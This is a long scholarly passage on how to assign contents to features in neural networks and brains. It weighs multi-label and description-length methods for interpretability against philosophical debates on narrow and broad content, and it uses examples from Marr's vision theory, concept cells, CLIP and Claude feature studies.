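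*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each language-model feature five short labels instead of one long one. Its method, PRISM, collects 1,000 passages from the top 1 per cent of a feature's activations and sorts them into five clusters of similar text. A language model then labels each cluster by describing what its passages have in common. Since there are always five clusters, a feature with only one content should receive five similar labels. One feature of GPT-2 XL did, with nearly every label mentioning units of time. Another feature in the same model received five labels with little in common.

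To test a description, the researchers generated text that fits it and used AUC to measure how often this text activated the feature more strongly than ordinary text did. A useless description should score about 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, while the single labels from OpenAI's project scored 0.64.

This comparison favors PRISM, because a method with five attempts will often get one right by luck. When the researchers gave each feature descriptions that belonged to other features, the best of the five still scored 0.65, as high as OpenAI's single labels. The rise from 0.65 to 0.85 is good evidence that PRISM finds at least one description that suits the feature. But its five real descriptions averaged only 0.65, so many of them may be poor. On sparse-autoencoder features from Google's Gemma model, even the best of five scored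 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 for single labels from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined method. The test also doesn't measure whether the five descriptions together cover most of what activates the feature, which is the main reason for wanting more than one.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also groups a neuron's activations by meaning, but it repeatedly checks each description against the neuron and revises it. The revised descriptions predicted activations significantly better than labels written in a single pass. Researchers can also split the feature itself instead of lengthening its label. All of these methods avoid a long formula, but they still need a rule for how many descriptions or parts are enough. PRISM uses five descriptions, as a compromise between coverage and what people can take in.

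### Counting the bits

The minimum description length principle promises a less arbitrary rule by measuring a label's length and its fit in the same unit. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the same set of inputs and can both tell which inputs fit any given label. The sender wants to tell the receiver which inputs activate a feature. The sender first transmits a label and then whatever further information the receiver needs to get every input right. A good label makes the second part short, but a long label makes the first part long. The principle is to choose the label with the smallest total:

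$$\text{total bits} = \text{bits for the label} + \text{bits for the activations given the label}.$$

Suppose that the feature in the example is active on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and that a label fits $n$ of them, $k$ of which are active. With an efficient code, the activations cost about

$$n\,H\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right) + (10{,}000-n)\,H\!\left(\frac{100-k}{10{,}000-n}\right) \text{ bits}, \quad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

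The function $H$ gives the average number of bits needed to report a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability $p$. It peaks at one bit when $p$ is one half and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. Without any label, reporting the activations takes 808 bits.

The sender also has to encode the label. It could pick concepts from Mu and Andreas's list of 1,105, which takes about 10 bits for each concept and 1.6 for each connective, or it could spell the label out at 8 bits per character, counting spaces.

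| Label | Bits for activations | Total, concepts from a list | Total, spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 441 | 451 | 465 |
| cat or car front | 211 | 233 | 339 |
| cat or car front or fox | 172 | 205 | 356 |
| animal or vehicle | 514 | 536 | 650 |

Adding "or fox" saves about 40 bits, because the receiver no longer needs to be told about four rare exceptions. Encoding the addition takes 12 bits with the list and 56 when spelled out, so the three-part label is best under the first code and the two-part label under the second. "Animal or vehicle" comes last under both, but it is closer to "cat" than it was on IoU, because the receiver still learns from it that the other 9,000 inputs hardly ever activate the feature.

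Unlike the Akaike criterion, which Roche and Sober applied to the frog, this method penalises the words in a label, no matter how similar the effects of cats and foxes are.

### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to sparse autoencoders. What they send is the activations of the autoencoder's features, along with its decoder. Verbal labels would be a further step, so a feature's name adds nothing to the total. If $L_0$ features out of $D$ are active on a token, and each activation takes $B$ bits to write down, the cost per token is at most roughly

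$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify which feature is active. The decoder is sent only once, so with enough data it adds few bits per token. For an existing autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 features active and 7 bits for each activation, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 of the model's own activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. This comparison is slightly biased in the autoencoder's favour, because the autoencoder recovers only 93 per cent of the variation in those activations.

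The usual way of training these autoencoders pushes $L_0$ down, and this can go too far. In the extreme case, every possible text of 128 tokens would have its own feature. Only one feature would be active for any given text, but specifying which one would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the total at 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, still well above 1,405. These totals leave out the decoder, which would be enormous.

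They also trained autoencoders of different sizes on pictures of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. Small autoencoders with many active features learned dots and fragments, while large ones with few active features learned whole digits, much like individual pictures from the data. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging because most people would describe digits as made of strokes, and the method was not set up to look for them.

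Description length can also limit the number of overlapping features. Suppose two properties are each present in a tenth of inputs. An autoencoder could have one feature for each, or three features, with one for each property alone and one for both together. The three-feature version always has fewer features active on average, so a preference for sparsity favours it. If the properties are independent, however, it needs 0.95 bits per input, while the two-feature version needs 0.94. It gives a shorter description only when the properties often occur together. If nine-tenths of the inputs with one property also have the other, it needs 0.60 bits.

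### What the code leaves to the theorist

In these examples, a researcher has to pick a code, though not a penalty. Ayonrinde and colleagues show how much the choice of code matters with an example in which half of all pictures show an animal and half of those animals are birds. Describing the pictures with separate features for "bird" and "other animal" takes 1.62 bits per picture. It takes 1.50 bits with a code that first specifies whether there is an animal and then, only if there is one, whether it is a bird. The pictures are the same in both cases, but a researcher who allows the second code has a reason to prefer a general "animal" feature with a narrower "bird" feature beneath it. Similarly, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations, notes that a code may give a shorter description if it can group parts that always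 act together instead of listing them separately.

The researcher also decides how accurate the description has to be. Ayonrinde and colleagues fix a tolerance for the reconstruction error before comparing lengths, and round off the activations as far as that tolerance allows. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, let the user set this threshold and look for the simplest explanation that meets it. Some threshold is necessary, because calling a part of a network "a mathematical function" is short and true but tells us almost nothing. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues add that the complexity of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and abilities.

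Even a demanding standard for judging a description can be the wrong one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines a small language model that gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". The researchers broke the model's weights into small components and looked for a set that could produce this answer. They found a set of six that gave "her" a probability of 0.895 when run alone. But when they switched some of the supposedly unimportant components back on, in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. A description with 150 components kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of test. The short description was therefore adequate only if the test was to reproduce the answer with everything else switched off. The paper also discusses whether to describe the activations, the weights or the computation. Its own method shortens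 descriptions of the weights, as a stand-in for the computation, and it leaves a general measure of a computation's simplicity as an open problem.

Under minimum description length, much of the theorist's choice therefore becomes a choice of code and standard of accuracy. This is still better than choosing a penalty directly, because a researcher can state the code before looking at any feature and use it for all of them, which makes it harder to favour a particular label. The choice of code also matters less as data accumulate. With ten times as many inputs in the same proportions, "or fox" would save about 400 bits, and the three-part label would score better under both codes.

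The code may even be a reasonable way to measure tractability in Egan's sense. A list of concepts that people already use gives "fox" a short code, while "undetached fly part" would have to be built from several concepts. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small formal language for labels, with fixed elements for things like exact words and topics. Its labels were as accurate as ordinary descriptions and more concise, and because they all used the same elements, the researchers could compare the complexity of features in different layers. Those comparisons depend on which elements the language includes, but that choice is explicit.

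The principle can't distinguish a regular error from a correct representation. If foxes reliably activate the feature, a label that mentions them will shorten the description, whether the feature represents foxes or misrepresents them as cats.

### Simplicity among other virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares explanations of neural networks by drawing on a long debate in the philosophy of science about what makes one explanation better than another when both fit the evidence. Simplicity is one of the paper's "explanatory virtues", with three measures. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, conciseness is its length in bits, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce it.

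Different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. If we count concepts, "cat or car front" and "animal or vehicle" are equally simple, although the first covers 120 inputs and the second 1,000. If we count characters, "cat or car front" is slightly simpler. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that it is still an open question how to define simplicity for explanations of networks.

Another of their virtues is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation $E$ has this virtue if no small change to it would increase

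$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ is its complexity. If the logarithm is to base 2 and $k$ is in bits, this is the total description length with its sign reversed. "Cat or car front" is therefore easy to vary under the code that picks concepts from a list, since adding "or fox" improves the total by 28 bits. When the sender spells labels out, the same change makes the total 17 bits worse. The criterion is useful against someone who rescues a label by adding a disjunct for every counterexample, but it depends on the code as much as description length does.

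Judging other virtues takes evidence beyond a single set of activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation fruitful if it predicts data that were not available when someone proposed it, and unifying if it connects observations that seemed unrelated. "Vertical rails" does better on both counts than "cradle or autobus or fire escape". Vertical rails are what the three have in common, and the label predicts that the neuron will respond to banisters and prison bars. If the neuron ignores them, the list may be the better label, even though it is less simple and less unifying.

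Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard these virtues as signs that an explanation is true, whereas Egan prefers salient and tractable contents because they help readers. For labels, these virtues are most closely connected with truth when an extra disjunct records an accident. Four foxes are a small sample, and if they activated the feature by chance, it will mostly stay inactive on new pictures of foxes and the shorter label will predict better. But if foxes keep activating the feature, the longer label describes its activations more accurately. Whether those activations are errors is a separate question, which depends, as with "coffin", on what the network uses the feature for.

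## General contents that cover more than one environment

To make a content cover more cases, a theorist can choose a more general property instead of adding to a list of specific ones. Philosophers have examined this option most closely in a debate about David Marr's theory of vision. The question is whether physically identical perceivers who live in different surroundings must have internal states that represent the same things.

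Content is narrow if every exact duplicate of a perceiver must share it, and broad if it depends partly on the perceiver's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) illustrates the difference with a penny, whose exact copy must have the same shape but need not be in the same pocket. A narrow content may be very general, because "narrow" and "broad" don't refer to how many kinds of thing a content covers.

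### Burge's cracks and shadows

In 1986 Tyler Burge imagined a perceiver with a visual state that small shadows normally cause. A physical duplicate lives where cracks normally cause the same state. Everything that happens in their eyes and brains is the same. Burge concluded that the first perceiver's state represents shadows and the duplicate's represents cracks.

Burge argued along the same lines about Marr's theory. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, sets out the argument in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

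1. Marr's theory attributes contents to visual states.
2. It identifies the most basic of these states, and the information they carry, by the physical things that normally cause them.
3. If the normal causes were different, the contents would be different too.
4. Different surroundings, perhaps with different laws of optics, could cause exactly the same events in a perceiver's eyes and nervous system.
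5. The perceiver's states would then have different contents, although nothing physical inside the perceiver would have changed.
6. The theory classifies some perceptual states by their contents.
7. The theory can therefore classify the states of two physically identical perceivers differently.

Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, traces the argument that normal causes should fix content to two claims about Marr's theory, and accepts both. The first is that vision works only because the surroundings have certain regular features. The second is that the theory is meant to explain successful vision, so it assigns contents that make visual states accurate in the normal case. If both perceivers' states represented shadows, the one who lives among cracks would be wrong nearly all the time. Burge avoids this result by giving the states different contents,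 but a single content that made both perceivers accurate would also avoid it.

### Segal's crackdow

In papers from 1989 and 1991, Gabriel Segal suggested that both perceivers represent a more inclusive property, "crackdow", which covers both cracks and shadows. Their states then have the same content, and both perceivers are normally right. Segal thus rejects step 2, because the content is no longer tied to what causes the state in one environment.

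Segal thought there were limits on how general a content could be. In a passage that Egan quotes, he wrote that what a state represents is "tightly constrained by what is exploited at the next stage" of processing. If the next stage treats cracks and shadows the same way, it gives no reason to say that the earlier state distinguishes them. A later stage may still distinguish them, since people can tell shadows from the boundaries of surfaces even in black-and-white pictures, partly from differences in blur and texture. So an early state might represent crackdows and a later one shadows.

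Egan objects that Segal needs a content that duplicates would share in every possible environment, not just in two. Such a content would be "wildly disjunctive", with a separate item for each thing that could be the state's normal cause in some environment. She doubts that it would help explain the next stage of processing any better than an uninterpreted structure. This is a good objection to a content for all environments, but it has less force against crackdow, which has only two items.

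She answers Burge by rejecting step 1. She regards contents as part of the gloss that accompanies Marr's theory. She argues that, on Burge's account, moving a perceiver to a place where the normal causes were different would make a different theory of vision true of the perceiver, even though the functions, algorithms and neurons had stayed the same. She finds this implausible.

In *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, Francescotti (1991) also defends Marr against Burge's reading, but without denying that the theory involves content. Marr did use facts about the environment to work out what visual states represent. For example, he argued that vision represents solid objects as generalised cones, the shapes made by moving a cross-section along an axis. He based this partly on the assumption that points close together in a silhouette are also close together on the object. Francescotti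 replies that a fact can help us discover a state's content without being part of what determines it. A doctor may likewise identify an infection from a patient's travels, though the travels aren't part of what makes it that infection. Marr's methods are therefore compatible with both Burge's view and Segal's.

*Content Computation and Externalism* lists Patricia Kitcher, Martin Davies and Lawrence Shapiro as agreeing with Burge that the contents in Marr's theory are broad. Davies's example of identical components in a visual and an auditory system makes Segal's approach look harder to extend, because a single content for both components would have to cover both surfaces and sounds.

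### One theory, one content

Morton proposes a compromise, which allows different theories of the same mechanism in different environments. Suppose that a visual system measures some quantity $M_0$ in the image and uses it to work out a quantity $M_1$ in the scene. It succeeds because, in its surroundings,

$$M_1 = F(M_0).$$

A theorist could interpret the same output as a different quantity, $M'$, in other surroundings that made $M'$ depend on $M_0$ in some regular way, $M' = F'(M_0)$, provided they could also interpret the system's states as computing $F'$.

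These conditions are harder to meet than they may appear, because later stages use the output of earlier ones. Suppose that on Earth an early stage's output gives the distance to a surface, but in another environment it gives the surface's temperature. A later stage that calculates an object's size from its distance and the size of its image would also have to produce something accurate in the other environment. Morton says that Burge gives no convincing example that meets the conditions, but sees no reason to think that one is impossible.

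Within a single theory, however, Morton requires identical physical states to have identical contents. Otherwise a theorist could change a state's content whenever that content turned out to be wrong, and it would be trivial to explain why vision succeeds. Someone who wants one theory for both of Burge's perceivers therefore has to find a content that suits both, and cannot say that the state represents shadows in one and cracks in the other.

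### A textbook for two planets

Egan adapted Segal's example into a story about a theorist in this position. She uses the story to show how much ease of explanation affects the choice of content. Segal would not accept that conclusion, because he believes in narrow content.

A mechanism called Visua computes the depth of nearby objects and surfaces from small differences in where points fall in the retinal images. Its states vary with edges, which are changes in depth, so the computational theory informally describes it as representing edges. Twin Visua, a physical duplicate on another planet called Twin Earth, computes the same mathematical functions with the same algorithms and neural hardware. But light behaves differently there, and Twin Visua's states vary with shadows instead of object boundaries. Tracking shadows helps the local animals see what is where, so Twin Visua is a visual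 mechanism too.

An editor asks the theorist who described Visua for a new edition of their textbook to sell on both planets. The theorist can keep the account of the mechanism but has to change the account of what it represents, because Visua doesn't track shadows on Earth and its twin doesn't track edges on Twin Earth. The theorist decides that both mechanisms represent "edgedows", a more general property that includes edges and shadows.

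Edgedow is still a distal content, since edges and shadows are both out in the scene. It is also still broad. On a third planet, which Egan calls Triplet Earth, a duplicate of Visua might have states that vary with the borders between warm and cool ground. These borders are neither edges nor shadows, so an edition for all three planets would need a still more general content, and a fourth planet might call for another. Egan remarks that edgedow is nevertheless "narrower" in a sense than edge or shadow. Although it covers more things, it depends less on what any one planet is like.

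A proximal content would not need repeated revision. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, points out that the zero-crossings in Marr's theory correspond to discontinuities in the image in every environment. In some environments they might also track physical edges. She thinks a theorist should then say that they represent edges, because that would help to explain how the animal learns about its surroundings, while a content about the image would not.

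Edgedow has a milder version of this problem. Readers on Earth want to know how an animal can see where a table ends. Telling them that it detects edgedows answers the question only if they also learn that edgedows on Earth are edges. Readers on Twin Earth need to learn that theirs are shadows. The new edition therefore has an appendix for each planet, linking edgedows to what the animals there track. Readers complain that the book is harder to use, and sales on Earth fall sharply. The editor gives up on an "intergalactic" edition meant to cover every environment and gives each planet its own account of what the mechanism represents, alongside the shared account of how it works.

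### When generality is worth its cost

The story makes edgedow look like a poor choice, but some questions are easier to answer with a general content. Brian Loar, whose argument Egan discusses, imagines a diary that could have been written on Earth or on a planet where another liquid fills the lakes. One entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We can explain why the diarist stayed on shore without knowing which liquid it was. The diarist believed that the local liquid was rough and that nobody should swim in it when it is. Giving a separate explanation for each liquid would hide what the cases have in common, and would be no better at predicting what the diarist will do next.

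People want different things explained in the diary and the textbook. Rough water keeps swimmers on shore whichever liquid it is, so the general content is enough to explain why they stay there. But explaining how Visua helps an animal see requires knowing what Visua's states track on the animal's own planet, which the general content edgedow doesn't specify.

Egan describes Shimon Ullman's work on motion, which shows how much of an explanation can depend on local facts. Ullman proved that three distinct views of four points are enough to work out their arrangement in space, provided that the points belong to a rigid body and do not all lie in one plane. A visual system that treats moving points as parts of a rigid body will usually get shapes right on Earth, where most things are rigid. In a world of soft, flowing things, it would perform the same calculation and often get their shapes wrong.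 A content general enough for both worlds would explain the system's success on Earth only if one added that most things there are rigid.

A general content may not make the explanation shorter. For two environments, an explanation that uses one general content and a supplement for each environment is about as long as one that uses two specific contents and no supplements. The general content shortens the explanation mainly when many environments share the relevant feature, or when the question is only about what they share.

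Egan accepts that generality is desirable in any explanatory theory, other things being equal. But she doesn't need contents to be general, because on her view the mathematical description of a mechanism already applies in every environment. Contents can therefore be as specific to one environment as the readers' questions require. Segal can't take this option, because he believes that contents belong to the theory itself and that duplicates must share them. For him, a content that changed from planet to planet would make the theory less general.

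### How errors become accurate responses

Widening a content can remove errors, as adding "or pellet" to the frog's did. Suppose Visua's state occurs 100 times on each planet. On Earth, edges cause it 95 times and shadows in dim light cause it five times. On Twin Earth, shadows cause it 95 times and edges five times. The table shows how many occurrences would be accurate under each of four contents.

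| Content assigned | Accurate on Earth | Accurate on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| edge on both planets | 95 | 5 |
| shadow on both planets | 5 | 95 |
| edge on Earth, shadow on Twin Earth | 95 | 95 |
| edgedow on both planets | 100 | 100 |

Edgedow does best, but only because it counts the five exceptions on each planet as correct. An animal on Earth that takes a shadow for a kerb may still lift its foot for no reason. If its state represents an edge, we can explain the misstep by the state's being wrong. If the state represents an edgedow, it was accurate, and the mistake must have come later, when the animal responded to a shadow as if it were an edge. The state can still be wrong in some cases if it represents an edgedow, for instance when a random burst of neural activity triggers it with no edge or shadow present.

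Morton agrees with Egan that a theory of vision should also account for failures outside an animal's usual surroundings. Suppose the animals on the two planets are alike only in this mechanism, and the rest of the Earth animal's brain makes it step up wherever the state indicates an edge. If moved to Twin Earth, the Earth animal would keep stepping up at shadows. The content "edge" explains why, since nearly all of the animal's states would be false there, whereas with "edgedow" nearly all of them would be true.

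This case also limits what Segal's proposal can cover. The later stages of the two animals' brains use the mechanism's output differently, so by Segal's rule about the next stage, the two states may differ in content. If the animals were complete duplicates, the one from Earth would do as well on Twin Earth as the animals that live there. No misstep would then support the content "edge", and the case for a shared content would be much stronger.

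### Telling a general property from a disguised list

"Edgedow" might just be a new name for a list, like "flellet". To find out, we can ask what the cases have in common and whether the content predicts anything about untried cases.

The system should exploit the common feature, and we should be able to describe that feature without mentioning the internal state. Without the second requirement, any list of things that trigger the state would qualify, because triggering it would count as a common feature. Sometimes the common feature is an effect. For example, flies and beetles look different, but both feed a frog, so "frog food" is a general content if the capacity in question is feeding.

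With cracks and shadows, the common feature may be a cause. Marr had to explain why a sharp change in brightness that appears at several widths of blur usually corresponds to a single thing in the scene. As Francescotti describes it, his answer was that the things responsible for such changes, including shadows, creases and the boundaries of surfaces, each have a definite location, rather than being scattered about or made up of waves. Cracks share this feature with shadows, and early vision relies on it, so "localised change in the scene" is a reasonable candidate for a general content. But it also covers creases and ink lines, so it isn't equivalent to "crack or shadow". The name "crackdow" is misleading if it stands for the whole class, and limiting it to cracks and shadows requires an explanation of why the other members are left out.

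Testing a new case can help to decide between these readings. Suppose an animal has been shown only cracks and shadows, and researchers then draw a thin ink line on the surface. If the state represents localised changes, the line should activate it. If it represents only cracks and shadows, the line should not, apart from occasional mistakes. Regular responses to ink lines, creases and wires would be strong evidence against the reading limited to cracks and shadows, though a single response would prove little. As with the labels of network features, the researchers would have to state their predictions beforehand.

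Hilary Putnam's example of water shows the same difference. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has another chemical structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if some of the liquids people called "water" on Earth had been H<sub>2</sub>O and the rest XYZ, the word would have referred to anything that was either. If those liquids had had a huge number of different structures, people would probably have counted any liquid with the right observable properties as water. Both meanings include H<sub>2</sub>O and XYZ, but only the second, more general one includes a newly discovered liquid with the same observable properties and a third structure.

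By these tests, edgedow looks more like a list than Egan suggests in describing it as a more general property. The story includes no feature that edges on Earth share with shadows on Twin Earth, apart from setting off the same mechanism and helping animals to see. Many other things help animals to see, so that effect is not specific enough to define the property. Knowing that edgedows include edges and shadows also doesn't help anyone predict what will set off the mechanism on Triplet Earth. Because light behaves differently on the two planets, edges and shadows presumably have similar effects on the retina, but a content based on that similarity would be proximal.

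The appendices support the same conclusion. A book about frogs could say that they detect food and add a list of the insects in each region. Readers could skip that list and still understand how detecting food keeps a frog alive, but they would need the appendices on edgedows to understand how Visua helps an animal see.

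## One content across several kinds of input

Edgedow was meant to cover two planets, but even on a single planet a content may have to cover sights, sounds and written words. This can happen in two ways. An animal's visual and auditory systems may contain the same type of mechanism, with each copy processing its own signals. Or a single internal state may respond to a person's face, their written name and the sound of that name. Only the second case gives a reason to assign the state one content that covers everything that activates it.

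### The visex and the audex

Martin Davies imagines two identical components, the visex in a visual system and the audex in an auditory system. Egan regards them as the same computational mechanism because they compute the same mathematical functions.

The simplified version of Marr's filter shows how one calculation could serve both vision and hearing. Given the brightness values 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 along a row of points, it produced 0, 10, −10, 0. The output would be the same if those six values were the loudness of six neighbouring pitches. In vision, the change of sign marks a place where there may be an edge. In hearing, it would mark the pitch at which a band of noise begins. The mathematical contents are the same in both cases, but the cognitive contents differ because the filter is used for different tasks.

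Egan thinks real animals may contain such a pair. In 1999 she called it likely that each sense has a copy of Marr's filter, since the filter only smooths a curve. In her later paper on mental content, she says more cautiously that the idea is "not implausible". Her argument doesn't depend on whether such pairs exist, because it concerns how a theory should classify the two components if they do.

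Davies agrees that the visex and the audex have different contents, but uses the example to argue that a computational theory should count them as different mechanisms, even though they are physically identical. On Davies's view, such a theory sorts mechanisms partly by what their states represent.

Someone could accept that conclusion and still hold that only what is inside an animal matters to psychology, because the rest of the visual or auditory system is inside the animal too. Egan goes further and says that, for a theory about one component, the surrounding organism "is just so much environment". In 1992 she based this on Marr's principle of modular design, under which theorists should split a large process into parts that they can describe independently. By 1999 she was also arguing that a description that leaves out a component's surroundings is more general, because it applies to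 more cases. She compares this to Noam Chomsky's suggestion that another organism might have the brain state that constitutes a person's knowledge of language, but use it for moving around.

It follows that the states in a theory of vision are not essentially visual. Some critics have treated this as close to a refutation. Egan replies that a visual state is one that has visual content under the interpretation suited to its actual surroundings. Shapiro (1997), in *A Clearer Vision*, objects that Egan takes the goals of the whole theory from one of its levels, the level of algorithms. In Shapiro's view, explanations at Marr's top level, which concerns what a system computes and why, refer to the environment and content.

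Egan and Shapiro may be closer than this suggests. Egan's theory proper includes an ecological component, which would contain facts about light for the visex and about sound for the audex. So even for her, the complete theories of seeing and hearing differ and share only the account of the mechanism. She and Shapiro still disagree about whether the theory needs contents in addition to those facts.

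### Cells that respond to a face and a name

The visex and the audex are two components that send their output to different places, but some individual cells in the human brain respond to several kinds of input. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described these cells in 2005 in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They worked with eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find where the seizures began.

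The researchers first showed each patient about 90 pictures of people, places, animals and objects. They then showed three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response. Of the 993 units they recorded (single cells, or small groups that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture. Fifty-one of these responded to varied pictures of the same person (38 units), landmark (six), animal (five) or object (two).

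One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a mask as Catwoman, and her written name. It did not respond to other women in the Catwoman costume. The name looks nothing like a face, so a proximal content could cover all these inputs only by listing them. The content "Halle Berry" describes what they have in common and also explains why the cell did not respond to the other women.

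Another unit responded to the Sydney Opera House and its written name, and also to the Baha'i temple in Delhi, which has a similar white roof. The patient had also identified the temple as the opera house, so the unit's response matches the person's mistake. Egan notes that theorists look at "characteristic patterns of error" when they assign contents. If the unit's content is the opera house, we can explain its responses to both the temple and the name, whereas "white building with a roof like shells or petals" might explain its responses to the pictures but not to the name.

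*Explicit encoding of multimodal percepts by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga and colleagues, 2009) added sound. Patients saw three pictures of each person or thing, read its name, and heard a computer voice say the name. Some cells responded to all of these, and such responses were more common in the later stages of processing within the medial temporal lobe. A few cells responded to the researchers, whom the patients had met only a day or two before. Natural selection can't have given a cell the function of indicating a particular neuroscientist, so a teleological theory would have to derive that content from learning.

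These labels are less certain than the famous examples suggest. A cell that responded to Luke Skywalker in all three forms also responded to Yoda, another character from *Star Wars*. It might represent one of the characters, both, or something about the films. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a cell in this region responds to about half a per cent of the things a person can recognise. For someone who recognises 10,000 things, that is about 50. If the researchers picked 94 pictures at random, such a cell would respond to about 0.5 of them on average. Among the cells that responded at all, about three in four would respond to exactly one picture, and so would seem to respond only to that one.

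The experimenters also decide which differences between stimuli to examine. If they sort the pictures by who is in them, they will find cells that correlate with people. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, calls such experimental variables "objective determinants of content, not content itself". The correlation with pictures of Halle Berry is a fact about the cell, but calling the cell's content "Halle Berry", rather than "Halle Berry and about 50 other things", also reflects an interest in how people recognise her.

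### Spiders, apples and written words

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI, reports something similar in CLIP, an artificial system with one network for images and another for text. OpenAI had trained the two to produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to pictures of the word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or played by someone in costume.

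All of these inputs were images. Goh and colleagues examined only the image network, which received the word "spider" as pixels. The neuron therefore links what an image shows with text written in it, which is narrower than linking sight with hearing.

The link could also cause errors. CLIP classified a photograph of an apple as a Granny Smith with a probability of 85.6 per cent. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, the model classified it as an iPod, at 99.7 per cent. This was a mistake because the task was to name the object. A neuron whose content was "iPod" would already have been mistaken, whereas one whose content was "something to do with iPods" would have been accurate, and the mistake would have come later, when the model treated a word as evidence of an object.

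### An eye made of punctuation

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes features in Claude models that respond to the same thing in prose, in ASCII art (pictures built from keyboard characters) and in SVG (code that lists the shapes in a picture). The researchers removed every comment or description from the drawings that could have revealed the subject. These preliminary results come from chosen examples, so they show that such features exist but not how common they are.

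In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature was active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the @ signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, and on the small circles used as eyes in an SVG face. The range of languages makes it unlikely that the feature represents spelling. The drawings are stronger evidence, because a line of code such as `<circle cx="35" cy="40" r="5" fill="black"/>` isn't spelled like a word for an eye.

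The feature activated on the shape only when it was part of a face. An @ on its own didn't activate it, but two @ signs did when they followed the top two lines of a head. In SVG, one large circle for the face was enough. The colour of the circles and the number of characters in each line also made a difference. This dependence on context fits the label "eye" quite well. A black circle can be an eye in a face or a wheel on a car, so anything that detected eyes in drawings would have to take the rest of the drawing into account, though it would need less context to recognise a word for an eye.

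When the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the rest of the face, the activation disappeared, even in a complete yellow face. If the feature represents eyes, it missed these. Claude processes text in order, so its activations on one line can't depend on later lines. The same thing happened with a dog drawn by a person. No nose feature was active when the circle for the nose came before the eyes, but one was active when the researchers moved the circle after them. So for drawings, the label "eye" has lower recall than it would if the model could process the whole drawing first.

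The label "eye" also needs some interpretation. Taken strictly, it would make every one of these activations an error, because neither an @ sign nor the word "eye" is an eye. The content "cat" had the same problem with a photograph of a cat. People who use the label presumably mean that this part of the text describes or depicts an eye, which is a reasonable content for a language model because it receives only text.

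### The dog's collar

Anthropic's researchers then used features from a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to examine an SVG drawing of a dog. A "mouth and lips" feature was most active on the left of the two curves that form the dog's mouth, which came soon after the eyes in the code. After the researchers moved the left curve to the top of the file and the right curve to the bottom, the feature was most active on the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle. It stayed active throughout the code for the collar and into the code for the bell.

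The feature's response to the collar was a mistake if the feature represents mouths, but correct if it represents mouth-like shapes, because a red rounded rectangle would make a good mouth in another drawing. Anthropic suggests this resemblance as one possible explanation for the response and the collar's closeness to the eyes as another, and leaves the question open.

The reordering is some evidence against a label that mentions only shape. The collar had the same colour and shape in both versions, so that label would not explain an increase in the feature's activation on the collar. But the activation may have been just as strong before the reordering and less noticeable beside the curves. Comparing the collar's activation in the two versions would show whether it increased. The bell is also hard to explain with the shape label, unless the activation takes time to fade.

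Reordering the code may also have changed the picture, because SVG paints shapes in the order the code lists them. A curve moved to the top of the file may end up hidden under the dog's head, leaving less of a mouth to find. A better experiment would change the order while keeping the finished picture the same.

Other drawings could distinguish between the labels more directly. The table shows what three labels predict, including one that refers only to the order of the code. The label "mouth" allows for occasional mistakes.

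| Part of the drawing | "mouth" | "mouth-like shape" | "first part after the eyes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red rounded rectangle at the neck, straight after the eyes | inactive | active | active |
| the same rectangle in a drawing of a house | inactive | active | inactive |
| green triangle at the neck, straight after the eyes | inactive | inactive | active |
| small black square where the mouth belongs, well after the eyes | active | inactive | inactive |

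The first row is close to what Anthropic tried, and it counts against "mouth" unless the activation was a mistake. Testing the other three rows would show whether it was a mistake. If the feature ignored the house and the triangle but responded to the black square, "mouth" would be the best of the three labels and the collar would be an exception. Researchers would need many drawings of each kind, since one collar is too little evidence.

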